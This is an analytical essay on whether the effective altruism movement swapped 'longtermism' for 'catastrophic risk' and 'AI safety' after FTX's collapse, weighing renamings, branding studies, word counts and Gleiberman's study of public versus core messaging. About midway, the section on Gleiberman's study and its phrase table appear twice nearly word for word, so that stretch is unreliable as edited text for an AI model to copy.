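MacAskill preferred to promote "longtermism" (in its weaker sense) because it was closer to his real reason, and he said it wasn't obvious which term was better for public relations. So he and Nanda could both be honest by using the words they already preferred. A longtermist who used Nanda's pitch would be in a more awkward position, because it wouldn't give their real reason.

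A commenter who replied to Barnes accused the 2022 posts of this, writing that it is "very misleading" to tell people AI might kill them if you only take seriously the catastrophes that kill everyone and would ignore one that left a few survivors. By that standard, the later move to "catastrophic risk" made the movement more honest. The accusation fits a longtermist who talked about the listener's death while thinking mainly of future generations, but not Nanda, who said openly that he cared about both kinds of disaster.

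Alexander had seen part of this problem. He wrote that philosophers motivated by longtermism "should say so", but he preferred "existential risk" when talking to everyone else, partly for clarity and partly to head off accusations of not caring about people who are suffering now. The second reason is about reputation, and he gave it seven months before FTX went bankrupt.

### Barnes's guess and the replies

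In late November 2023, Barnes posted his guess that the shift was "(almost entirely)" about public relations. He was well placed to hear gossip, but he called himself "pretty uncertain". His evidence included the new name of one Open Philanthropy team, several posts he linked to and some conversations he didn't describe. He also blamed longtermism's image in general, so even if he was right, the FTX scandal may have been only part of the image problem. He was most troubled that hardly anyone had acknowledged the change or explained it. The movement had promoted MacAskill's book loudly and then all but disowned the word "longtermism".

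Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, denied that the guess applied there. The organisation had renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks", and Townsend said the change "really was not based on PR". Townsend said the organisation wanted a heading that would suit both donors who give to protect future generations and donors who worry about the danger in the next few decades, since both could support the same charities. The heading would still cover charities that only made sense to a longtermist, Townsend added.

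This is believable, partly because Townsend found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see the movement turn away from it. He had no personal reason to excuse the change, although he was speaking for his employer. *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, Giving What We Can's web page for the cause area, also says near the top that its title used to be "Safeguarding the long-term future". Further down it says that the threats affect "everyone who could ever live", which an organisation trying to hide its longtermism would have cut.

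The page doesn't fully fit Townsend's account, though. It says the new title better reflects the causes and organisations the group now recommends, which is a reason about charities, while Townsend's reason was about donors. The two reasons are compatible. But the page also warns readers who care less about future people that they might be less interested in this cause, which is odd if the title was chosen to welcome them.

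Claire Zabel, who had led the Open Philanthropy team whose new name Barnes cited, replied to him. She traced her preference in vocabulary to shorter AI timelines and to a draft from the summer of 2022, and wrote that it "isn't mostly a PR thing for me". She was describing her own argument about vocabulary, not the team's decision, but her reply is the closest thing to an explanation from the person in charge.

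In *EA and longtermism*, Zabel (2023) published a memo she had written for a retreat in July 2022. She wanted recruiters who worked on existential risk to talk about it directly and say less about effective altruism and longtermism. Her reasons concerned accuracy, honesty and recruitment. She thought the word "longtermism" made people think of sustainability and far-off concerns, which is misleading when the speaker expects dangerous technology soon. She also found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on something much more specific. And she worried that the movement was losing able people who found its philosophy too abstract but would gladly help to prevent a disaster.

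She also wrote that effective altruists working on global health and animals complained that the existential-risk crowd was harming their reputation, and she thought "brand separation might help". She added that existential risk had nearly or wholly caught up with effective altruism in public relations "over the last year". She lightly edited the memo before publishing it in June 2023, so she could have written that sentence before or after the FTX collapse.

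Zabel's point about honesty counts against the rebrand charge. If the old introduction to effective altruism gave recruits the wrong idea of where they were heading, the movement misled them by keeping its vocabulary, and a more specific name would have been more honest. But her memo recommended "existential risk", so it doesn't explain why her team ended up with "global catastrophic risks".

### Open Philanthropy's two new names

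Open Philanthropy changed names twice more in the autumn of 2025, and gave its reasons at length both times.

In October Coefficient Giving renamed the AI programme it had called "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", partly so that people would stop thinking it opposed technology. In a footnote to the announcement, it gave two smaller reasons. The new name is shorter, and it is better to say "what you're for, not what you're against", which is standard marketing advice. The funder also cited accuracy, since some of the best grants might help to secure AI's benefits instead of preventing its harms. But it conceded that it could have described such grants under the old heading, as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes. So the old name fitted slightly awkwardly, and the funder might have kept it if nobody had misread it.

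The announcement came in the same month that Sacks and Kwon questioned the motives of AI safety groups, and the funder may have wanted a friendlier name for that reason. The new name dropped the word "risks". The old name contained neither "longtermism" nor "existential", so this wasn't a switch from "longtermism" to "catastrophic risk".

The following month the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had started as more or less the staff of one foundation, Good Ventures, which belongs to Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It now advised many donors, but outsiders still took it for the couple's private office. According to its notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, some journalists also thought it was part of OpenAI, and some grant seekers confused it with George Soros's Open Society Foundations.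 The word "Open" no longer fitted either, because the organisation had given up its early practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts.

The main reason has some support outside the announcement. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the new name marked the funder's start as an openly multi-donor organisation, and that other donors had given over $200 million through it in 2025. That was roughly double the year before. A funder seeking new wealthy donors would obviously benefit from a name that doesn't suggest someone else's foundation.

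In February 2025 Open Philanthropy's leaders decided to look for a new name, with help from a naming agency, but to keep the old one if they found nothing they loved. People desperate to escape a damaged name wouldn't usually accept keeping it as a fallback. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Vox, in an interview republished by QOSHE as *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), that "there's not a problem that it's trying to solve". That slightly overstates the case, given the confusion his communications director described. But the old name didn't refer to FTX, and dropping it didn't stop anyone from using the word "longtermism".

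### Testing the brand

Critics who think the movement chose its words for their appeal can point to an $88,240 grant from Open Philanthropy to Rethink Priorities, a research group in the movement. Open Philanthropy lists the grant as funding "experiments testing public responses to different branding strategies" within effective altruism and longtermism. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* dates it to April 2024 and lists it under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, the team that had dropped "longtermism" from its name.

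The researchers openly suggested in their proposal, Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, that the results might help leaders decide whether to stop promoting "effective altruism" and turn to other brands or single causes. One reader wondered why nobody had already funded such work, and whether people feared that focus-grouping their message would look inauthentic. David Moss, who managed the research team, replied that it had privately run many narrower tests, such as tests of advertisements an organisation was considering.

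Rethink Priorities published its results in November 2024. About 1,200 British adults rated several ideas, each with a short description, from 1 to 7. "AI safety" averaged 6.00, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95 and "longtermism" 4.75, and the researchers estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. In a separate study of about 2,100 American adults, longtermism did badly in all three groups: those who saw only the names, only the descriptions, or both.

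Someone choosing words purely for their popularity would choose these. But the results came about a year after Barnes noticed the shift, so they can't have caused it. Older tests could have caused it. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill mentioned research by the same group in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better with the public than "existential risk". But a Rethink Priorities researcher told Barnes that this work hadn't been designed to compare the terms directly, that nobody knew which was better for public relations, and that such tests often gave surprising results.

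People can change a name to improve their image without any data, and they may guess correctly which name will be more popular. Moss's team set up prediction markets on six of its findings, and the bettors got four wrong. For example, they expected "effective altruism" to be more popular than "global catastrophic risk reduction". But they correctly expected people to like "longtermism" less than "existential risk reduction".

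Rethink Priorities cautioned against making too much of its early results and wrote that advocates should not "disguise their true beliefs" to suit public taste. It also published the findings openly. Both facts make deception less likely. But by May 2025, according to Moss's updates on Manifund, later tests had influenced changes to the front page of effectivealtruism.org, the movement's introductory website.

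### Correcting a mistake and protecting an image

Stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, because an organisation that cared only about its image would publish much the same explanation as one that cared only about accuracy. Both motives probably played a part in most of these cases, since several people have to agree on a new name and they may have different reasons. The two motives also tend to lead to the same words. Rethink Priorities suspected that people disliked "longtermism" partly because they couldn't tell what it meant and partly because it sounded like an ideology. If so, a clearer word would also have been more popular.

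Suppose a clinic treats everyone for free, but its neighbours think it charges. Painting "free" on the door both corrects the mistake and improves the clinic's reputation, so an observer couldn't tell which was the motive. We would learn more from how the clinic responded to a mistake in its favour, such as a rumour that all its nurses were doctors.

By this test the organisations do fairly well. The cheerful name "Navigating Transformative AI" could suggest a funder mostly interested in AI's benefits, but the funder made clear in its announcement that catastrophe was still its main concern. In 2026, the main menu of Giving What We Can's website has an "Existential Risk" entry, with "Protect future generations" underneath. The site still uses "Global Catastrophic Risks" elsewhere, so the organisation hasn't reversed its renaming. But an organisation that had changed its wording only to avoid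 awkward terms would hardly have put "Existential Risk" in its main menu.

Coefficient Giving's record is more mixed. Its public account of the new name never mentions effective altruism, although Vox called the association inescapable. On the movement's own forum, Coefficient Giving's staff asked whether the relationship would change and answered, "Nope." Torres complained in 2022 of the same gap between the language used inside and outside the movement. Berger did discuss effective altruism with a general audience in September 2026, when an interviewer raised it. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said that the effective altruist label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken many hits to its reputation. He added that Coefficient Giving still funds a lot of the movement's infrastructure.

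## Whether the vocabulary changed, and whether FTX marks the turn

Critics and defenders of the reframing mostly agree that it happened but disagree about why. Their evidence for it is largely a few renamed programmes and observers' impressions. None of the replacement terms was new. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so it is hard to attribute a change that began around then to either event.

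### The terms in order

| Date | Term | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Existential risk | Bostrom introduces the term |
| 2008 | Global catastrophic risk | Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edit a book called *Global Catastrophic Risks* |
| 2012 | Existential risk | Cambridge gets a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| 2016 | AI safety | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets out a technical agenda |
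| About 2017 | Longtermism | Effective altruists start using the word |
| Summer 2022 | Longtermism | *What We Owe the Future* takes it to a mass audience |
| May 2023 | Extinction | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on AI risk |
| November 2023 | AI safety | The British government hosts an AI Safety Summit |
| 2025 | "Everyone dies" | Yudkowsky and Soares put it in the title of their book |
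| 2026 | Existential risk | Giving What We Can has it in the main menu of its website |

"Longtermism" is the newest of the disputed terms, and "catastrophic risk", the term said to have replaced it, is much older. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk", co-edited a book called *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, 14 years before FTX went bankrupt.

"Existential risk" had attracted mockery long before FTX, too. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) searched a news database and found British newspapers pairing the phrase with AI as early as 2007. When the Cambridge centre appeared in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

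Technical researchers were already avoiding the phrase "existential risk". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reported that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought this was partly because research that might one day help prevent extinction usually helps with smaller problems too, and researchers like to explain their work with a concrete example. But they also thought that the press's taste for science fiction had put some academics off the subject. So when FTX was about a year old, people in the field already had a reputational reason to write about "safety" and not mention extinction.

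Critch and Krueger, by contrast, chose to write about extinction instead of global catastrophic risks in general. They said extinction was more concrete and more people would agree that it mattered. They also distinguished "existential safety" from the safety of present-day systems, such as self-driving cars. Both were academics trying to interest computer scientists, so their choice suggests that "catastrophic" was not obviously the respectable word.

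### Open talk of extinction

On 30 May 2023, six and a half months after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

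This is the main counterexample to the charge that the movement switched to softer language. The organisation had "AI Safety" in its name and "extinction" in its statement, so readers could not have thought the organisation was mainly worried about problems such as biased hiring software.

The statement came at the end of a spring of public warnings about AI. In March more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned of the danger. When Nerlich ran her search on 8 June, British newspapers were reporting that an adviser to the prime minister thought AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile account of the year's coverage, cites Time magazine's cover for 12 June, which read "The End of Humanity".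 Online searches for existential risk from AI rose sharply that spring and then fell back.

The Conversation reported that newspaper articles using the word "apocalypse" hardly ever mentioned AI until 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than mentioned nuclear weapons.

The statement doesn't refute the whole charge, though. It doesn't mention future generations, and someone who cares only about people now alive could sign it as readily as a longtermist. It also calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", which is close to the language of global catastrophic risk. So it is good evidence that people in the field kept talking about extinction after FTX, but no evidence that they kept talking about longtermism. Many of the signatories had never belonged to the movement, so their choice of words is weak evidence of how its members talked.

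People have kept talking about extinction since FTX collapsed. Yudkowsky and Soares used no euphemism when they titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By September 2026 such warnings were common enough that the US president dismissed them as a hoax.

### Whether "longtermism" declined alone

The evidence that the word "longtermism" declined is better. Open Philanthropy stopped using "near-termist" in 2021 but kept "longtermist" for the other half of its work, so it evidently didn't yet consider that word a liability. By November 2023, its community-growth team had dropped "longtermist" too.

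The Longtermism Fund, which pooled donations for projects to protect the future, became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can stopped managing the fund's communications. Townsend said in the replies to *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* that it did so to have more independence in evaluating the group that made the grants, and not because of "brand association". The fund's new name contains neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". In each of these examples the old word disappears, but no single new word replaces it.

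In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) complained about the shift on 27 November 2023 and said he had noticed it over about the previous six months. That would put the start in late May, half a year after FTX failed and within days of both the extinction statement and the 2 June publication of Zabel's memo, *EA and longtermism*. Organisations take months to rename things, and observers take months to notice, so this timing doesn't rule out FTX as the cause. But if everyone had dropped the word in a panic after the bankruptcy, Barnes would probably have noticed by February.

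One commenter replying to Barnes weakly disagreed that there was a shift. The commenter wrote that the movement's organisations still seemed to favour longtermist projects, and that the Long-Term Future Fund was still around while a fund for global health had closed. Favouring the same projects is a matter of priorities, which can stay the same while the words change. The fund's survival is a fair point about words, since it had kept its name.

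There is much less evidence that use of "existential risk" declined. The best candidate comes from Brooks, Botas and Gordon, three fellows of the Future of Life Foundation, who collected every post and comment on the Effective Altruism Forum from 2024 and 2025 and built a tool for tracking keywords. In July 2025 "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk". Brooks attributed this to people worried about animal suffering becoming more vocal. The tool has no data from before FTX collapsed, so it can't show whether "existential risk" was more common then.

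On this evidence, "longtermism" probably became less common as a name for funds and programmes. "Global catastrophic risk" replaced "existential risk" in some places, but there is no good sign that "existential risk" became less common overall.

### What researchers have counted

A proper count of the terms would be better evidence than a handful of names, but nobody appears to have published one that compares "longtermism", "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "AI safety" on the movement's own pages before and after November 2022. Several researchers have made related counts.

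*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) comes closest in method, because it tracks word use in OpenAI's web articles year by year. The articles mentioned "risk" 12 times in 2021, 45 times in 2022, 203 times in 2023 and 386 times in 2024. "Safe" and "safety" reached 687 mentions, while "ethics" stayed in single figures. "Alignment" rose earlier, from 4 mentions in 2021 to 57 in 2022, and then fell to 37 the next year. The study also used archived pages to show that OpenAI had relabelled a 2023 article about its plans for AGI from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

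But OpenAI is not an effective altruist organisation, and it had an obvious reason to write more about risk once millions of people were using its product. These are also raw counts of mentions, which can mislead when the amount of text changes. The figures below are invented to show how.

| Invented figures for one organisation's website | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 10,000 | 60,000 |
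| Mentions of "existential risk" | 20 | 60 |
| Mentions per thousand words | 2 | 1 |

Mentions have tripled, but the term's share of the text has halved. A defender could accurately quote the second row and a critic the third, but only the third bears on whether the organisation changed its emphasis.

The same thing happens with real data. Silva and Oduro found that the number of AI ethics papers at the conferences they studied rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but their share hardly changed because the conferences accepted about three times as many papers overall. Safety papers grew 38-fold in number and about 13-fold in share. These figures count papers by topic, though, and a paper can be about safety without using any of the disputed terms.

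Newspaper counts have similar problems. Nerlich found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", about 200 of them in British newspapers. The number began rising around 2017, five years before FTX failed. But she had no figure for the total number of newspaper articles about AI, so the phrase may have appeared more often only because newspapers were writing more about AI.

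Nanji reports, in *The Incredible Growth of AI-Related Terms in Media Reports*, that an analysis of ten years of online newspapers and magazines found that use of "AI safety" has spiked since 2022, and that "responsible AI" spiked as well. The article appears on a marketing website and is not strong evidence. But corporate policy departments use "responsible AI" more than effective altruists do, so if the two phrases rose together, something wider than the movement probably caused both increases.

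On the Effective Altruism Forum, the share of posts tagged "AI safety" began to climb in about autumn 2021, a year before the bankruptcy. "AI safety" became the most common topic in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the letter asking for a pause appeared. The related tag "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022 and then gave way to "AI safety", for no obvious reason. Neither the autumn 2021 date nor the March 2023 date fits a change that began with FTX, though tags are better evidence of what people were discussing than of how they described it.

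### ChatGPT and the governments

The strongest alternative to FTX as an explanation is the release of ChatGPT, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the release. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842.

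They then used software to label the type of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. Before ChatGPT, 37.7% of the articles contained at least one situation involving danger, compared with 44.8% afterwards. The number of such articles rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377, although their share rose by less than a fifth. The share of labels that were for warnings roughly tripled.

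Two people also read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud, but vague talk of AI as a threat also roughly doubled.

Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have proved that ChatGPT caused these changes, and their method couldn't separate its effects from those of other events in the same months. Still, the failure of a cryptocurrency exchange seems unlikely to have prompted general news sites to look for stories about AI-assisted fraud. Sweden had a similar surge. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which classified Swedish articles by the kind of risk they discussed, found that articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT, while articles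 about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk.

By the spring of 2023, then, ordinary readers were seeing the words "risk" and "safety" in articles about AI. An organisation that wanted to reach those readers had good reason to use the same words, even if FTX had never collapsed.

The release of ChatGPT explains the rise of "AI safety" much better than the fall of "longtermism", because it wouldn't have made a pandemic programme's old name embarrassing. FTX's collapse is a more plausible cause of the embarrassment, along with the critical attention that MacAskill's book had already brought to longtermism. Forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner, which Zabel cited, could explain why people who worked on AI stopped needing the word, but they also do little to explain why a pandemic programme would drop it.

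Governments are a weaker explanation, mainly because they acted late. Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when Barnes was already complaining about a shift. The American government then set up an AI Safety Institute to advance what Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote as "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". Anyone who wanted to advise such bodies would naturally describe their work as AI safety. That may have helped keep the term in use, but it can't have started a change that was under way by the summer. People with ties to the movement were already working in government, so the movement may also have influenced governments.

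### A count that would separate the causes

To test these explanations, a researcher would first choose a fixed list of organisations, including some that have since closed, before looking at their pages. The researcher would then collect archived copies of the same kinds of page from each one, such as its home page, its description of its work and its job advertisements. Copies from every three months between early 2021 and the end of 2024 would show whether the words changed and when they started to. Two snapshots, one from before November 2022 and one from after, would show only whether they changed.

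The researcher would count each term per thousand words and average the results across organisations, so that one with a very large blog didn't dominate. Someone would also have to read a sample of the mentions, because Giving What We Can's page on catastrophic risks gives its former title, and a page explaining that a group no longer calls itself longtermist would count as using the word.

The count would also need to compare the movement with AI policy groups that have no connection to effective altruism, since they went through the ChatGPT boom without the FTX scandal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "AI safety" rose from one to four mentions per thousand words in the movement and from one to three in those groups. Two of the movement's three extra mentions would probably have come anyway, and only the third would need an explanation specific to the movement.

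That comparison is useless for "longtermism", because groups outside the movement hardly used the word. A better comparison is with organisations inside the movement that work on pandemics. The collapse of FTX damaged them too, but ChatGPT had little bearing on how they described their work. If their use of "longtermism" fell as steeply in early 2023 as it did among the AI groups, ChatGPT and forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner would be poor explanations, and the critics' dating of the change to FTX would look much stronger. If only the AI groups dropped the word, or if the decline had begun by the summer of 2022, FTX would look more like a coincidence.

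## Whether the aims stayed the same and whether anyone was misled

The date of a new name doesn't show whether the grants behind it changed, or whether supporters believed something false about the work. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, examined both questions more thoroughly than the other critics. But she stopped collecting material in February 2023, before most of the renaming, so her study is mainly about an earlier change in wording.

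### The public face and the core

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, spent four years observing the movement's online forums without joining in. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum where several of the founders posted before the movement had a name. Much of the rest came from the web pages, strategy documents and grant records of more than 200 organisations, and from the personal sites of about 90 members. She read the texts for recurring themes, used web archives to see how organisations had changed the way they described themselves, and traced money from funders to recipients.

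Gleiberman concluded that effective altruism had two versions. The *public-facing* version, which appeared in popular books, talks and newspaper columns, was about giving to charities that fight poverty. The *core* version, which members discussed among themselves, was about preventing human extinction, above all from AI. Both versions used the same phrases, and she sets out what each phrase meant to each audience.

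| Phrase | Public-facing meaning | Core meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Expected-value calculations, often starting from subjective probabilities |
| Doing good | Helping people who are poor or ill | Supporting members of the movement who are trying to protect the future |
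| The most effective charities | Groups that hand out malaria nets or cash | Groups that work on AI and extinction |

Gleiberman calls such phrases "glittering generalities", a term from a 1939 study of propaganda for words that audiences approve of without asking what the speaker means by them. In her view, the ambiguity helped the movement gain a good reputation from its work on poverty, and if anyone later complained about the money going to AI, it let leaders reply that they had only ever promised to do good.

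## Whether the aims stayed the same and whether anyone was misled

The date of a new name doesn't show whether the grants behind it changed, or whether supporters of the work believed something false about it. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, examined both questions more thoroughly than the other critics. But she stopped collecting material in February 2023, before most of the renaming, so her study is mainly about an earlier change in wording.

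### The public face and the core

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, spent four years observing the movement's online forums without joining in. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum where several founders posted before the movement had a name. Much of the rest came from the web pages, strategy documents and grant records of more than 200 organisations, and from about 90 members' own sites. She read the texts for recurring themes, used web archives to see how organisations had changed how they described themselves, and traced money from funders to recipients.

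Gleiberman concluded that effective altruism had two versions. The *public-facing* version, presented in popular books, talks and newspaper columns, was about giving to charities that fight poverty. The *core* version, which members discussed among themselves, was about preventing human extinction, above all from AI. Both versions used the same phrases, and she set out what each phrase meant to each audience.

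| Phrase | Public-facing meaning | Core meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Expected-value calculations, often starting from subjective probabilities |
| Doing good | Helping people who are poor or ill | Supporting members of the movement who are trying to protect the future |
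| The most effective charities | Groups that hand out malaria nets or cash | Groups that work on AI and extinction |

Gleiberman calls such phrases "glittering generalities", a term from a 1939 study of propaganda for words that audiences approve of without asking what the speaker means. In her view, the ambiguity helped the movement earn a good reputation from its work on poverty. It also let the movement's leaders answer any later complaints about money going to AI by saying they had only ever promised to do good.

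The two versions were also stages of recruitment. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small core of committed members at the bottom. It called the people who dropped out "leakage". A funnel is not sinister in itself, but Gleiberman objects that the focus changed as people moved down it. The movement's own survey in 2017 found that newcomers usually put poverty first, and that AI appealed to them more the longer they stayed.

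Gleiberman traces the beliefs at the bottom of the funnel to the transhumanists around Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the early 2000s, whose agenda she describes as "now rebranded as 'longtermism'". Her evidence that the same people were involved is good. Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, whose first logo Bostrom helped create. Also in 2007, Carl Shulman, whom she counts among the movement's most influential thinkers, posted an agenda on Felicifia that she finds virtually identical to the current longtermist one. This shows that worry about extinction was there from the start. It is weaker evidence that everyone who came to share that worry also accepted the rest of transhumanism, such as uploading minds to computers.

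So Gleiberman does allege a rebrand, but the new label in her account is "longtermism", the word that critics say the movement dropped after FTX. She also thinks the movement became more open when it promoted the word, because it was at last presenting its main aims to the public. If she is right, the best-known longtermists were unusually candid in the summer of 2022, and any later retreat from the word would have made the movement less open again.

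### What members wrote to each other

Her most striking example is an exchange on Felicifia in 2011. A high-school student had noticed that the careers organisation that became 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was "exactly the right thing" to do. The leader said the organisation should talk about lives saved in public, let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and direct resources to that cause later if an excellent opportunity came up.

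Four years later Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA", because sending money to Africa was the only part of EA that was immediately recognisable as good. Scott Alexander, who supported charities working on AI risk, agreed that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". By April 2022, before FTX failed, he had reversed this advice and wanted the movement to open with the warning that AI might kill you and everyone you know.

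Another of her examples has a more innocent explanation than concealment. Nick Beckstead, who later worked at the FTX Future Fund, helped to start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and presented himself to the press as focused on global poverty. Meanwhile, he was writing a dissertation about existential risk, and an extract from it won a contest at Bostrom's institute. But Kaufman (2023) points out in *When Did EA Start?* that Giving What We Can was then devoted to global poverty. Press interviews with the head of such a group would mostly be about poverty.

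Jan Kulveit, who joined the movement in 2016 and shared the core's priorities, disliked how far the outward-facing material differed from what the core believed, and said that, with some exaggeration, it resembled "a conspiracy or a church". A former employee of one of the movement's organisations was disturbed to hear people say, with a wink, that poverty was just a way to get people in the door. But another member, who had come for the poverty charities and took several years to accept longtermism, "never felt duped" and thought that anyone willing to compare causes openly would naturally end up considering some strange ones.

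### How much the study proves

Gleiberman says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", and any reader could have found the forum posts she quotes. 80,000 Hours had put AI and other existential risks at the top of its public list of problems since 2016, so it's hard to call that priority a secret. Techdirt, which relies on her study, also says the movement planned its "bait-and-switch" in plain sight, but a bait-and-switch only works on people who haven't seen the plan.

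Many people hadn't seen it, though. In *EA 1.0 and EA 2.0*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had followed the movement from outside for some time called its turn from proven charities to speculative arguments "baffling". That person had missed public information about the movement's priorities. A reply quoted 80,000 Hours as reporting that 34% of the members it surveyed intended to give to work on existential risk.

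The movement's leaders knew about such misunderstandings. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that the Centre for Effective Altruism understood effective altruism quite differently from many members of the public. A guide for local organisers from the same year warned that newcomers who heard only about poverty might later feel they had been victims of a "bait and switch", and advised organisers to mention less familiar causes too. This advice suggests that people in the movement were trying to correct a false impression and that earlier outreach had helped create it.

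Gleiberman has "no doubt" that everyone working for the movement sincerely believes they are doing good, but sincere people can still mislead others. Someone who believes that AI could kill us all has a strong reason to keep quiet about it if talking about malaria brings in more recruits. A donor could accept that such a person meant well and still object to not being told.

Her selection of texts is a more serious problem. She started with web searches, followed links, and gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about how to describe the movement. Posts on that subject will naturally include worries about public relations. Gleiberman reports how many texts she analysed, but not how many of them recommended saying less in public. The study therefore shows that influential members proposed the strategy and that some followed it, but not how common the practice was.

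She also interviewed no members, because she expected more candour on the forums. The movement had published many guides on how to talk to outsiders, and the Centre for Effective Altruism advised members to consult it before giving interviews. When she asked the Centre to confirm that it had bought a manor house near Oxford, it asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying, so she got the title deeds from the land registry.

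Even so, interviews would have let the writers explain themselves. Oliver Habryka, who helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in 2021 that the movement shouldn't turn entirely to longtermism, mainly because that would break "some implicit promises" to the outside world. Gleiberman thinks Habryka wanted to preserve the public's perception of the movement. But Habryka wrote about keeping promises, which is a better reason, though it also implies that the public had some grounds to expect work on poverty.

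Interviews with donors would have helped even more. Gleiberman infers what outsiders believed from journalism, academic papers and the remarks of members and leaders. That evidence is enough to show that many people were mistaken, but not that they would have declined to donate if they had known the truth.

*Effective altruism and the strategic ambiguity of doing good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised the study for members. One commenter, who had only skimmed the article, liked the background research but found the conclusions forced, and compared them to theories about a "deep state" in which a secret group controls tens of thousands of others. The comparison is unfair to Gleiberman, who names most of the people she quotes and acknowledges that the leaders often disagree. But the commenter also complained that she had ignored simpler explanations, and there is at least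 one good one.

People may have changed their minds. In January 2023, three months before the study appeared, Kaufman guessed that many members had long agreed that future people mattered but had seen no practical way to help them, and that they changed focus once they saw one. He admitted that he might be projecting from his own path between 2011 and 2022. If many others took the same path, older members would appear keener on AI in a survey even if nobody had designed a funnel. This doesn't explain the advice that members gave each other in 2011 and 2015, but people could have changed their minds while a funnel also existed.

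### Whether the priorities moved

In the comments on Kaufman's history, lukeprog argued that the common story of a recent "pivot to longtermism" was mostly wrong, because the long-term future had been a major theme at the movement's first summit in 2013 and probably for some years before. Matthew Dahlhausen replied that nobody denied this, and that people were worried because longtermism had gone from one concern among several to the dominant one, in funding and in the material that newcomers read. They could both be right, since longtermism could have been a major theme for years and still have taken a growing share of the budget.

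The plainest statement about priorities in the years after FTX comes from Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy. When it renamed its AI programme in October 2025, it said that it was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it chose or judged grants. It would keep funding technical research to make advanced AI trustworthy and controllable, work on laws and policy, and efforts to bring more people into the field. Its open calls for proposals did not change.

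The critics are right that this programme's aims stayed the same. But they know this because the funder said so in the same statement that announced the new name, so it is hard to argue that the name was meant to hide that fact.

The evidence is weaker for the team that had dropped "longtermism" from its name. Its grant to Rethink Priorities for research on branding suggests that it was still interested in longtermism's prospects, but a funder might also pay for such research to decide whether to drop the word.

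Some longtermists feared that new words *would* change the aims. MacAskill worried about a drift towards pursuing AI's benefits, and Coefficient Giving did say in 2025 that it expected, if anything, to broaden its AI funding, though it said its thinking about work on the benefits was still developing. Barnes feared instead that people would stop caring whether a disaster left any survivors.

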